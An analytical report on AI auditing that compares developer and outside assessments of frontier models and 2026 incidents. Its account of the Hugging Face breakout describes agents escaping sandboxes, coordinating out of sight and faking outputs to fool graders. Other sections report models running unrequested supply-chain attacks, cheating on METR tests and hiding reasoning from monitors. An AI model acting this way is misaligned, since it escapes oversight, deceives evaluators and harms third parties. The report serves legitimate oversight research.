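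Staff who are afraid to report a problem can give assessors the same answers as staff who have none to report. Readers of the assessors' report would probably not notice the difference, because in both cases the assessors would have seen the same models and records, held the same number of interviews and heard nothing alarming.

A list of approved employees makes the problem worse, because a source is easier to identify among six people than among several hundred. A developer could reduce employees' fear by stating in writing which subjects they may discuss with assessors and promising not to punish them for doing so. Assessors could also choose some interviewees at random and speak to them without a manager present. The company would then know less about who said what, and a request to speak to a particular engineer would not single that person out.

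### The cost of wider access

Some material that would help an auditor would also help a competitor, a criminal or a foreign government. Training methods are very valuable to other developers. A thief with the weights could run the model without its safeguards, and a detailed account of what a monitoring system misses would help anyone trying to evade it.

Giving assessors access to confidential information is risky mainly because the same few organisations assess several developers, so one person could learn the secrets of two competitors within a year. Even an honest assessor can't forget a useful training method before starting work at the next company. Cooling-off periods, which OpenAI's protocols include, can reduce this risk, but they make scarce specialists unavailable for a while. The number of extra people is a smaller problem, because six assessors add little to the number who already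 have access at a company with thousands of employees.

Developers can't assume that their secrets are safe if outsiders stay away. In December EconoTimes reported, citing the Financial Times, that the systems of Anthropic and OpenAI were highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. This is a reason to avoid creating extra copies of sensitive material or extra accounts that an attacker could steal. It also suggests that improving a company's own security might protect its secrets more than excluding six assessors.

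On-site work can keep a developer's most sensitive files inside the company. Transluce's staff, for example, will use devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. But a developer may be able to see what assessors search for on its equipment and learn which problem they suspect before they are ready to report it. An agreement could restrict who at the company may read those search records.

Government testers have an advantage when an audit requires secret information. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, a tester may need to know which steps are hard and which published instructions are wrong. A government can give that information to staff with security clearances, but would be reluctant to give it to a developer or a non-profit. Cleared staff also face legal penalties for leaks and can work in secure buildings. OpenAI cites the national security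 expertise of the American and British governments as a reason for working with them.

Clearances do less to solve other problems. A developer may fear that a government will use what it learns for regulation or to help its own country's companies. An American company may be willing to show CAISI things it would not show a British institute. And if the results are classified, the public must trust the government's account of them, as it must trust a developer's account of an internal test.

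Testing by the developer spreads the least information but also gives outsiders the least to check. It is easiest to defend for material that would be dangerous for anyone else to have, if an outsider can verify part of the work. For example, an assessor could check whether a developer trained a model on a particular safety test without taking a copy of the training data. It could run its own search program on the developer's computers under supervision and leave with only a list of matches. The assessor would still have to confirm that the developer had given it all the training data to search.

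## What different bodies found in the same models and incidents

Wider access and greater independence matter to an audit only if they change what the auditor finds. The most direct evidence comes from cases where a developer and an outside body examined the same model or incident. In two such cases from 2026, one involving a new OpenAI model and the other a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the developer and the outside body clearly disagreed.

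### GPT-6 Astra: agreement on ability, disagreement on behaviour

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model is the company's first at the Critical level of cyber capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

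An outside test supports the claim that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a commercial firm, worked with OpenAI to test Astra on real systems. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and Sol solved 34.

The bodies disagree about whether Astra stays within the limits of its task. OpenAI drew on the Hugging Face attack to build a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task attacks something it has no permission to attack. It also ran both models on tens of thousands of simulated tasks like those its staff give them, and counted how often they were flagged for serious misbehaviour. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the exact counts. UK AISI tested for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that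 other people's systems depend on. The UK AISI figures below come from The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: model went beyond its authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in 54,218 simulated tasks | 73 | 34 |
| AISI: model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had requested | 6.3% | 29.2% |

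Astra behaves better than Sol on OpenAI's measures but worse on AISI's. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If Astra's true violation rate in OpenAI's first test had been 29%, the probability of seeing no violations in as few as 20 runs would have been only about 0.1%.

More likely, the two bodies tested different things. OpenAI designed its test after an incident that it had studied closely and was training its models not to repeat. A model could learn to avoid that kind of misconduct and still misbehave in a situation that looks different. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated the system card to explain how one of its tests, a "honeypot" meant to tempt the model, related to Astra's training and to the Hugging Face attack. The update also warned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

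The set-ups also differed. AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. OpenAI says Sol's 48% came from a model without production safeguards, but does not make clear whether Astra also ran without them. If Astra had safeguards and Sol did not, the comparison would overstate the improvement.

Part of AISI's result may also reflect skill. Suppose both models attempted a supply-chain attack in 40% of runs, and Sol succeeded in about one in six attempts while Astra succeeded in nearly three in four. The rates of completed attacks would then be close to AISI's figures, even though both models were equally willing to attack. Astra would still be more dangerous, but more training in good behaviour might not be the right remedy.

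The count of flags has a different weakness, because the flagging system may rely on the models' chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there, and better at controlling what it writes, so the system may catch a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour. If it caught 90% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 42% of Astra's, for example, the two models would have misbehaved equally often. Socket adds that Astra drew more flags than Sol for searching for credentials, though fewer overall.

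OpenAI reported that Astra is harder to monitor, which is evidence that developers publish some unfavourable findings. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a summary published on launch day, does not mention AISI's tests. It covers the improved behaviour and the weaker monitoring, and refers readers to the full system card for more. AISI published its post on supply-chain attacks 25 days after the launch.

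### GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos: comparisons that stop halfway

Sometimes the outside body can't complete the tests needed to check a developer's findings. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) describes a case involving an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the safeguards, and that its external red-teaming (simulated attacks by people outside the company) had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, and Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked.

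Both accounts could be correct. OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but AISI's work on the earlier version doesn't show that it did. Changing a safeguard after an audit can also create new weaknesses, so a developer's claim that it has fixed a fault needs its own test.

AISI's capability tests are easier to compare with a developer's figures, at least in principle. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4% on AISI's hardest hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. In a separate test on a simulated company network, Mythos completed the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *AI Safety News*.

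With 6 successes in 10 attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. Anthropic could run the same test and get 35% without contradicting AISI. A sample this small would reveal only an extreme disagreement between a developer and a government.

Both sides would also have to let the model work for the same length of time. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that the longer agents worked on the test, the more likely they were to probe the limits of their environment. A government body running a short test could therefore find that a model behaved well, while a developer running a longer one found that it behaved badly, even if neither made an error or was biased.

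### The Hugging Face attack: two reports on the same events

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI started tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some found a way to leave messages for one another and got online. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's live systems.

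OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. On the same day, two METR employees and Redwood Research's chief scientist published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI drew on their work for its report, but they did not see that report before publication.

| | OpenAI | Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt |
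|---|---|---|
| Period examined | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, mostly the last week |
| Evidence | Its own systems, staff and training records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
| Purpose of the attack | Finding the answers to the test | Mainly learning how the scoring worked |
| Tampering with records | No attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see | At least 96 transcripts contain faked outputs, all apparently small trials |
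| Origins in training | Cheating increased during training | Outside the agreed scope |
| OpenAI's own response | Some early signals could have prompted earlier action | Outside the agreed scope |

#### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI describes the attack on Hugging Face as cheating, with the agents looking for solutions they were supposed to work out themselves. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about an automated grader, which they believed would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had got its answer in the wrong way. They had less need of the solutions, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to generate the correct final answer to any task.

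The agents feared a grader that read their transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI was not using one, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting their answers.

The outsiders' account of the motive for the main attack is probably more accurate, because it explains why agents kept going when they already had the answers. But both accounts could be partly right, since OpenAI also found that agents tried to deceive the grader, and different agents could have been looking for different things.

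The difference affects the remedy. If the agents were only trying to get the answers, a developer could prevent a repeat by keeping the answers out of reach. If they were trying to deceive whoever was checking their work, hiding the answers would not be enough, because that goal could also lead them to attack the grading system or tamper with their records.

A third account came from Hugging Face, the target of the attack. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Fortune inferred that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. But Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' raw chains of thought, found that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and that they joined in because they believed it would help other agents. Access to the agents' reasoning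 changed the conclusion, since their actions alone looked more innocent.

#### Whether the agents altered their records

The disagreement over the records matters for audits in general because so many depend on transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. About 7% of the transcripts contained outputs faked in this way. All the examples they found were short and obvious trials, but they could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

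OpenAI found that no observed attempt affected the logs seen by its graders and monitors. This seems to conflict with the investigators' report, but the two could both be right if the transcripts OpenAI gave the investigators differ from the logs its monitors read. In that case, an outside auditor should ask for the monitors' logs as well. If the transcripts and logs are the same, one of the two reports is wrong. Nobody appears to have publicly reconciled them.

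The numbers of impossible tasks don't quite match either. According to OpenAI, no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30–40% can't be solved in the intended way. If the creators are right, OpenAI's models had at some point found some other way to the correct answer on about 70 to 160 tasks. The creators' estimate may also be too high. An auditor could find out by checking how the models had solved a sample of these tasks.

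#### What only the developer reported

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's own conduct are in OpenAI's report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised them as several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. OpenAI's report gives the details:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
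- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over a shared internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incidents did not realise how significant the message board was.
- On 19 July, an alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems led to the investigation that uncovered the attack. Hugging Face had already announced a security incident on 16 July.

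Wijk and colleagues could not investigate any of this, because OpenAI set the dates and the agreed scope excluded both the company's safeguards and its handling of the incident. Their report alone would have told readers a lot about the agents and very little about the company. An outside report is therefore not necessarily more critical than the developer's own. If the scope is narrow enough, an independent auditor can be more accurate than the developer on every question it examines and still miss the developer's worst failures.

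OpenAI also had training records that the outsiders lacked. It found that agents' attempts to get around the limits of their environment had increased during one of the training runs behind the model mainly responsible, and that training had sometimes rewarded these attempts. Wijk and colleagues could not have found this with the access they had. They could not run that model, which OpenAI told them was also unavailable to its own researchers.

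But self-reporting leaves OpenAI's more reassuring claims unchecked. OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, and that its normal production set-up can make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems outside their task. Both claims could be true, but the inquiry did not test them.

#### Six days on site, with AI agents as readers

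OpenAI first invited the investigators for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in total. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. Each return visit led them to revise their report substantially.

They also checked whether OpenAI had given them a complete set of transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though many transcripts lacked small pieces of the agents' work. Any auditor that relies on a developer's records could use a similar check if it has a second record to compare them with.

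The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. At one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would take a person reading full time about 30 years. The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided.

Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues list this as a serious limitation. The agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents whose records they were reading. The investigators did not catch them lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had happened. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents'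 output was often wrong or overconfident. The magazine called the inquiry "not exactly a complete study".

That criticism is fair, but OpenAI faced much the same problem, because it reviewed millions of records of its models' work, more than any human team could read. An outside team could reduce the risk by having a model from a second developer read the same records, then examining those on which the two models disagreed. OpenAI might resist sending such records to a competitor's model, but the outside team could run a downloadable model on OpenAI's own computers.

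OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions noted in the text, such as one about how the main model was trained. That statement is more useful than none because readers can hold the investigators to it.

### When the tests themselves caused incidents

The Hugging Face attack began as a safety test, and other tests in 2026 went wrong in this way too. *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor mistakenly connected a test environment to the internet. AISI describes an incident of its own in its *Incident Report*. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that OpenAI described incidents involving AISI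 and Irregular as separate from the Hugging Face attack.

| | How agents reached the internet | What they did | When the body running the test noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | They got past its network controls | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | 8 days after the first break-in, by which time Hugging Face had already locked the agents out |
| Anthropic and a contractor | The contractor connected the test by mistake | Broke into three companies, stealing data in one case and planting malware in another | Months later |
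| AISI | AISI allowed it on purpose | Took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, with no known lasting harm | 3 days after the activity began |

AISI ran 122 attempts at a cyber challenge using seven models. In ten of them, an agent went beyond its task on the live internet. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that went beyond the task, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left.

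AISI noticed its incident soonest and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but this is weak evidence that governments run safer tests. AISI had 122 runs to monitor, while OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents working at once. CyberScoop pointed out that AISI's agents also had no need to escape, because the institute had given them internet access. OpenAI's controls failed against agents that were working hard to get round them. AISI had decided such controls were unnecessary, and it accepts that it was too slow to reconsider that decision as models improved.

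Tasks that seemed to have no legitimate solution were a cause of the incidents at both OpenAI and AISI. At OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board had never been solved by any model. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. AISI warns that this doesn't explain everything, since some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Checking beforehand that every task has a legitimate solution would take any kind of auditing body little effort, and AISI is introducing such checks.

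Other precautions could make the tests less informative. Real attackers have internet access and no filters, so a test without the internet may underestimate what a model can do and raise the miss rate. AISI plans to keep some access but restrict it more precisely and monitor the agents as they work. It is also arranging for METR, a non-profit, to review the incident.

Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows of such failures only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them otherwise. This fits Anthropic's case well but the Hugging Face attack less well, because Hugging Face had announced a break-in before OpenAI knew that its own agents were involved, and Hugging Face's investigation found traces that pointed to OpenAI. The argument also applies to governments. The public learned of AISI's incident from AISI, and although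 its agents had been active on a public website, others might not have connected them to a British government institute.

### What developers test and outsiders don't

Results can be compared only on the few topics that both the developer and an outside body examined. OpenAI's system card for Astra covers hacking and obedience to limits, as well as conversations about self-harm, protections for users under 18, hateful images, hijacking by instructions hidden in web pages, and refusals of harmless requests. Irregular tested only hacking skills, and AISI's published finding on Astra concerns only unsanctioned attacks.

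Developers have an advantage in testing for everyday harms. OpenAI built many of its tests from difficult conversations between real users and its models, and outsiders normally can't see those conversations. A government institute also has less reason to duplicate this work while it has few staff and is most worried about catastrophe. As a result, a developer's account of everyday harms gets less outside checking, although these harms may affect far more people.

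Errors in these tests are therefore more likely to last. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because the original test had been set up wrongly. OpenAI did this within three weeks, but without the correction, an outsider would have had to repeat the test to find the error. Readers can't easily spot such mistakes by comparing system cards either, because OpenAI warns that it changes its tests and graders between cards.

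Outsiders' tests are useful in a different way, because the developer has not trained or adjusted the model for them. AISI's result for Astra is an example. But outsiders usually have even less access than Wijk and colleagues had. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments rely on public information and products that anyone can use. They also want audits to cover social harms, such as addiction to AI, which the outside tests of Astra described above did not cover.

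Developers and outside auditors could both miss some failures. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, the model could do so without the monitors detecting it. There is no evidence that it does this without being told to. But if a model did, a developer, a non-profit and a government might all get the same reassuring score.

### How many of these are like-for-like comparisons

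A like-for-like comparison would have two bodies test the same version of a model, with the same safeguards and the same limit on its work, against the same standard, and neither would see the other's result first. Nobody appears to have published one for a frontier model. Each of the main cases falls short in a different way:

- **GPT-6 Astra:** OpenAI and AISI used different tests, and possibly different safeguards.
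- **GPT-5.5:** AISI could not properly test the final safeguards.
- **ChatGPT Agent:** CAISI found weaknesses that OpenAI had missed, but the two did not run the same test.
- **Anthropic's risk report:** METR judged the evidence that Anthropic had collected and did not collect its own.
- **The Hugging Face attack:** both sides studied the same events, but with different records and over different periods.

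The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Suppose a government institute finds serious faults in ten models before release, all missed by the developers' own tests. If the developers fix eight without publicity and the other two become news, a reader counting published cases would see two failures instead of ten. Outside testers may also never publish a test that finds nothing new, because it makes a dull report, and this biases the sample in the opposite direction. The number of faults that outsiders have publicly found therefore can't be converted into a miss rate for developers or anyone else.

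A developer and a government institute could produce the missing comparison with fairly little effort. They would agree on one stored copy of a model and one written test, run the test separately, and give their results to a third party before either saw the other's. The developer would have to agree in advance to publish both results, including any fault it repaired before release.

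## How the same test or rule is read differently

OpenAI and AISI used different tests on GPT-6 Astra, which helps explain why they disagreed about its behaviour. But they might have disagreed even if they had used the same test. Two bodies running the same test can give the model different tools, instructions or numbers of attempts. They can also score the same behaviour differently, or agree on the score but disagree about whether it crosses the standard's threshold.

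If two bodies disagree because they used different test settings, they can copy each other's set-up and run the test again, but that won't help if they disagree about how much danger the word "critical" implies.

### Test settings

Astra received two scores on the same day for ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best results of 62.7% and 99.9%. One organisation produced both, using a different harness for each. A harness is the software that passes a model its task, carries out its actions and controls what it can see of its earlier work.

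ARC Prize's Standard harness is deliberately plain and is the same for every developer's model. The model gets all the information it needs to solve each game, but it has to decide what to write down in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long conversation so the model can still use its earlier work.

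Suppose the model works out on move 50 that a door opens only after two switches are pressed in order. Under the Standard harness, the model still has that insight on move 200 only if it recorded it in its notes, whereas under the Provider Adapter the reasoning behind the insight is still available.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
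| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score more than the model's reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 percentage points. The higher score also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

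OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness five weeks before Astra's release. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI's researchers kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. OpenAI recommends that anyone comparing models use the settings in OpenAI's own products.

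OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but its argument is reasonable if the test is meant to show how well customers can expect the model to perform. ARC Prize wants to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and a feature that one company built for its own model distorts that comparison.

Comparing the two kinds of score is misleading. OpenAI announced Astra with the 99.9% figure, and many reports compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That comparison makes Astra look almost 13 times as good as Sol, but their Standard scores differ by a factor of eight. TNW admitted making this mistake in its own launch coverage.

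A developer that wants a high score for its advertising would want a low one in a safety audit. Suppose a standard restricted any model that scored above 80% on a test of some dangerous skill, and the score depended on the harness as much as it does in these games. The model would pass the audit with the plain harness and fail with the better one. The auditor should normally use the better harness, because a capable attacker would.

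In December 2024, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test. Epoch AI, which built the test, ran the released version of o3 in April 2025 and measured about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. Given these possible differences, nobody could tell from the two scores alone whether OpenAI had exaggerated.

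### Scoring rules

The same record of what a model did can produce different results under different scoring rules. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day.

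Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules for such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
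|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure |

The estimates are so far apart because they depend on a few long tasks. METR looks for the task length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If a model cheats mostly on the longest tasks, the rule for scoring cheating determines whether the success rate falls at all.

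In an invented example, a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 4 hours and 10 that each take 16 hours.

| | 4-hour tasks | 16-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Solved honestly | 14 | 3 |
| Failed honestly | 4 | 2 |
| Cheated | 2 | 5 |
| Success rate if cheating is failure | 70% | 30% |
| Success rate without the cheated tasks | 78% | 60% |
| Success rate if cheating is success | 80% | 80% |

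If cheating counts as failure, the success rate falls past 50% midway between the two groups, which is 8 hours because METR treats each doubling of a task's length as an equal step. If the cheated tasks are excluded, the rate is still 60% at 16 hours, and extending the trend gives a horizon of between 30 and 35 hours. That figure is a guess about tasks longer than any in the test, and it now depends on only five tasks. If cheating counts as success, the rate doesn't fall, so there is no time horizon.

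Each rule for scoring cheating rests on an assumption that an honest auditor could reject. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, though it may just have taken the easier route. Leaving out the tasks where it cheated assumes that they were no harder for the model than the others, but a model is probably more likely to cheat when it is stuck. Counting cheating as success makes little sense in a test of honest programming, but it makes more sense in a test of hacking, where finding hidden files is part of the skill that worries the auditor.

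The count also depends on detecting the cheating. Undetected cheating counts as a success, so two auditors with the same rule but different detection methods could report different horizons. METR also believes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so auditors who word them differently could get different scores.

METR produced all three estimates from its own test. If OpenAI had published 270 hours and METR 11.3 hours, many readers would have suspected OpenAI of inflating its result or METR of scoring too strictly. A difference between a developer's result and an outsider's is therefore weak evidence of bias until someone has compared the scoring rules. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

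### Joint tests by government institutes

Government institutes in several countries have run shared tests on the same models. These tests are useful here because the institutes had no commercial stake in the results and published many of the reasons they disagreed.

#### The 2024 pilot

In late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports their results on two public tests, in school mathematics and reading comprehension. The reading test includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

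| | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 89.9%, later corrected to 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5% | 73.3% | 82.7% |

The gap in the mathematics results came mostly from unintended differences in how the institutes ran the test. In Singapore's first result, the model appeared to get 10% of the problems wrong, almost three times the American figure. The institutes then shared their code and the model's answers, and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final number differently. After Singapore corrected this, its result almost matched the American one.

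The reading comprehension scores differed because the teams chose to instruct the model differently. The American team asked it to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two teams gave basic instructions. Neither approach was a mistake. An auditor who wants to know the most a model can do would use the American team's method, but one who wants to know what an ordinary user would get might not.

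#### Nine languages and two kinds of judge

A second exercise, which the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) presented in Paris, examined how results change with the language of the test and compared AI judges with human judges. The third covered agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the work of nine participants, including the European Commission and institutes from Singapore, Kenya, Japan and Britain.

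Singapore's institute ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages on two models. Some tasks asked the agent to commit fraud, while others were innocent but gave it a chance to leak private information. Two other AI models judged each record of the agent's work as a pass or a fail, and people fluent in each language judged the same records. Differences in test settings therefore can't explain the disagreements between the human and AI judges.

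One AI judge disagreed with the humans in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans, but both were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. In some cases, an agent started on a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. The human judges failed the agent for partly complying, while some AI judges passed it because it had not finished.

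The human annotators also sometimes disagreed with one another. One might see harm where another saw none, and some were more willing than others to mark a case as impossible to assess. Seah and colleagues give the example of an agent that sends a patient's personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Whether that counts as a leak depends on a view about privacy that the test's designers had not specified in advance.

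These disagreements are large compared with the differences an audit would need to detect. Suppose a standard required an agent to behave safely in 90% of tasks, and a judge was wrong in 15% of cases, always by passing an unsafe record. An agent that behaved safely in only 76% of tasks would score 91% and pass.

Another part of the exercise tested whether settings affect how models perform on hacking tasks. Institutes from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two downloadable models 119 challenges and varied the instructions, the tools, the randomness of the models' answers and the amount of text they could produce. Most changes had no substantial effect, although more randomness made one model perform worse.

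This seems to contradict ARC-AGI-3, where the settings were decisive. The hacking models may have been too weak to benefit. Allowing one of them twice as much text hardly improved its success on the harder challenges, probably because it had no useful approach to continue with. If so, the finding may not apply to stronger models.

The number of attempts still affected scoring. Over repeated attempts, one of the models had at least one success and one failure on each of 45 of the 79 easier challenges. Suppose a model solves a challenge in 20% of its attempts. An auditor who reports the average will score it at 20%, but one who checks whether it succeeds at least once in ten attempts has an 89% chance of recording a success. For a dangerous skill, the second measure is often the right one, because an attacker can usually try again.

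#### Singapore and Korea run the same scenarios

Of these exercises, the one in Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* (2026) comes closest to comparing auditors. Institutes in Singapore and Korea tested three models on 11 everyday jobs, such as handling a refund or setting up accounts for a new employee. Each institute ran every job ten times per model in its own test environment, for 660 runs in all. A run counted as fully successful if the agent did the whole job correctly and mishandled no sensitive data.

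| | Singapore | Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Model A: fully correct and safe | 39.4% | 8.2% |
| Model B: fully correct and safe | 13.6% | 2.9% |
| Model C: fully correct and safe | 2.1% | 0% |
| Model A: correctness conditions met | 85.1% | 73.2% |
| Model A: safety conditions met | 84.1% | 79.4% |

Both institutes ranked the three models in the same order, so a customer choosing one would have got the same advice from either institute. But an auditor whose standard required 25% of runs to be fully correct and safe would pass Model A in Singapore and fail it in Korea.

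The institutes attribute the gap to differences in their set-ups and in the software around the agents. Differences in grading probably explain little of it, because people who rechecked a tenth of the runs disagreed with the AI judge about equally often in both countries. The disagreement rate was 6% to 7% for correctness and 18% for safety.

The all-or-nothing score made the gap look larger because each run had to meet several conditions to pass. Korea's runs met individual conditions only a little less often than Singapore's, with gaps of 12 percentage points for one kind of condition and 5 for the other. If a run had five correctness conditions and four safety conditions, and the agent met each independently at the rates in the table, it would meet all nine in about 22% of runs in Singapore and 8% in Korea, nearly a threefold difference.

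Model C met about 60% of its safety conditions in both countries, even though it met only 7% of its correctness conditions in Korea. An agent that never sends an email can't leak anything in it, so the institutes marked a safety condition as not applicable if the agent never reached the relevant step. This happened to 82% of Model C's safety conditions in Korea. An auditor who had counted these as passes would have reported that the least capable model was the safest.

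A capable agent can still act unsafely. In Singapore's runs of one scenario in the full report, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), two models completed the job correctly every time, but none of those runs was fully safe.

### A hiring law and two counts of violations

New York City's Local Law 144 has produced a similar disagreement over a legal rule. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. According to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, employers must get an independent bias audit of the software every year, publish the audit, and tell candidates that they use such software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law.

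The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, examined the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential cases among the same companies (*NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026).

The Comptroller's staff counted 17 potential violations where the department found one. If all 17 were real, the department missed about 94% of them, though one company may account for several. The Comptroller's job in such an audit is to find failings in the agency, so the staff may have counted doubtful cases that an enforcement officer would have dropped. But the department's greater caution is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

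A major reason for the gap is that a company with no bias audit on its website may be breaking the law, or it may not use any software that the law covers. The employer is the first to decide whether the law covers its software, and the word "substantially" gives it plenty of discretion. According to a Comptroller's notice reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or did not post an audit. An inspector who treats a missing audit as compliance will pass most of the companies that hide their software.

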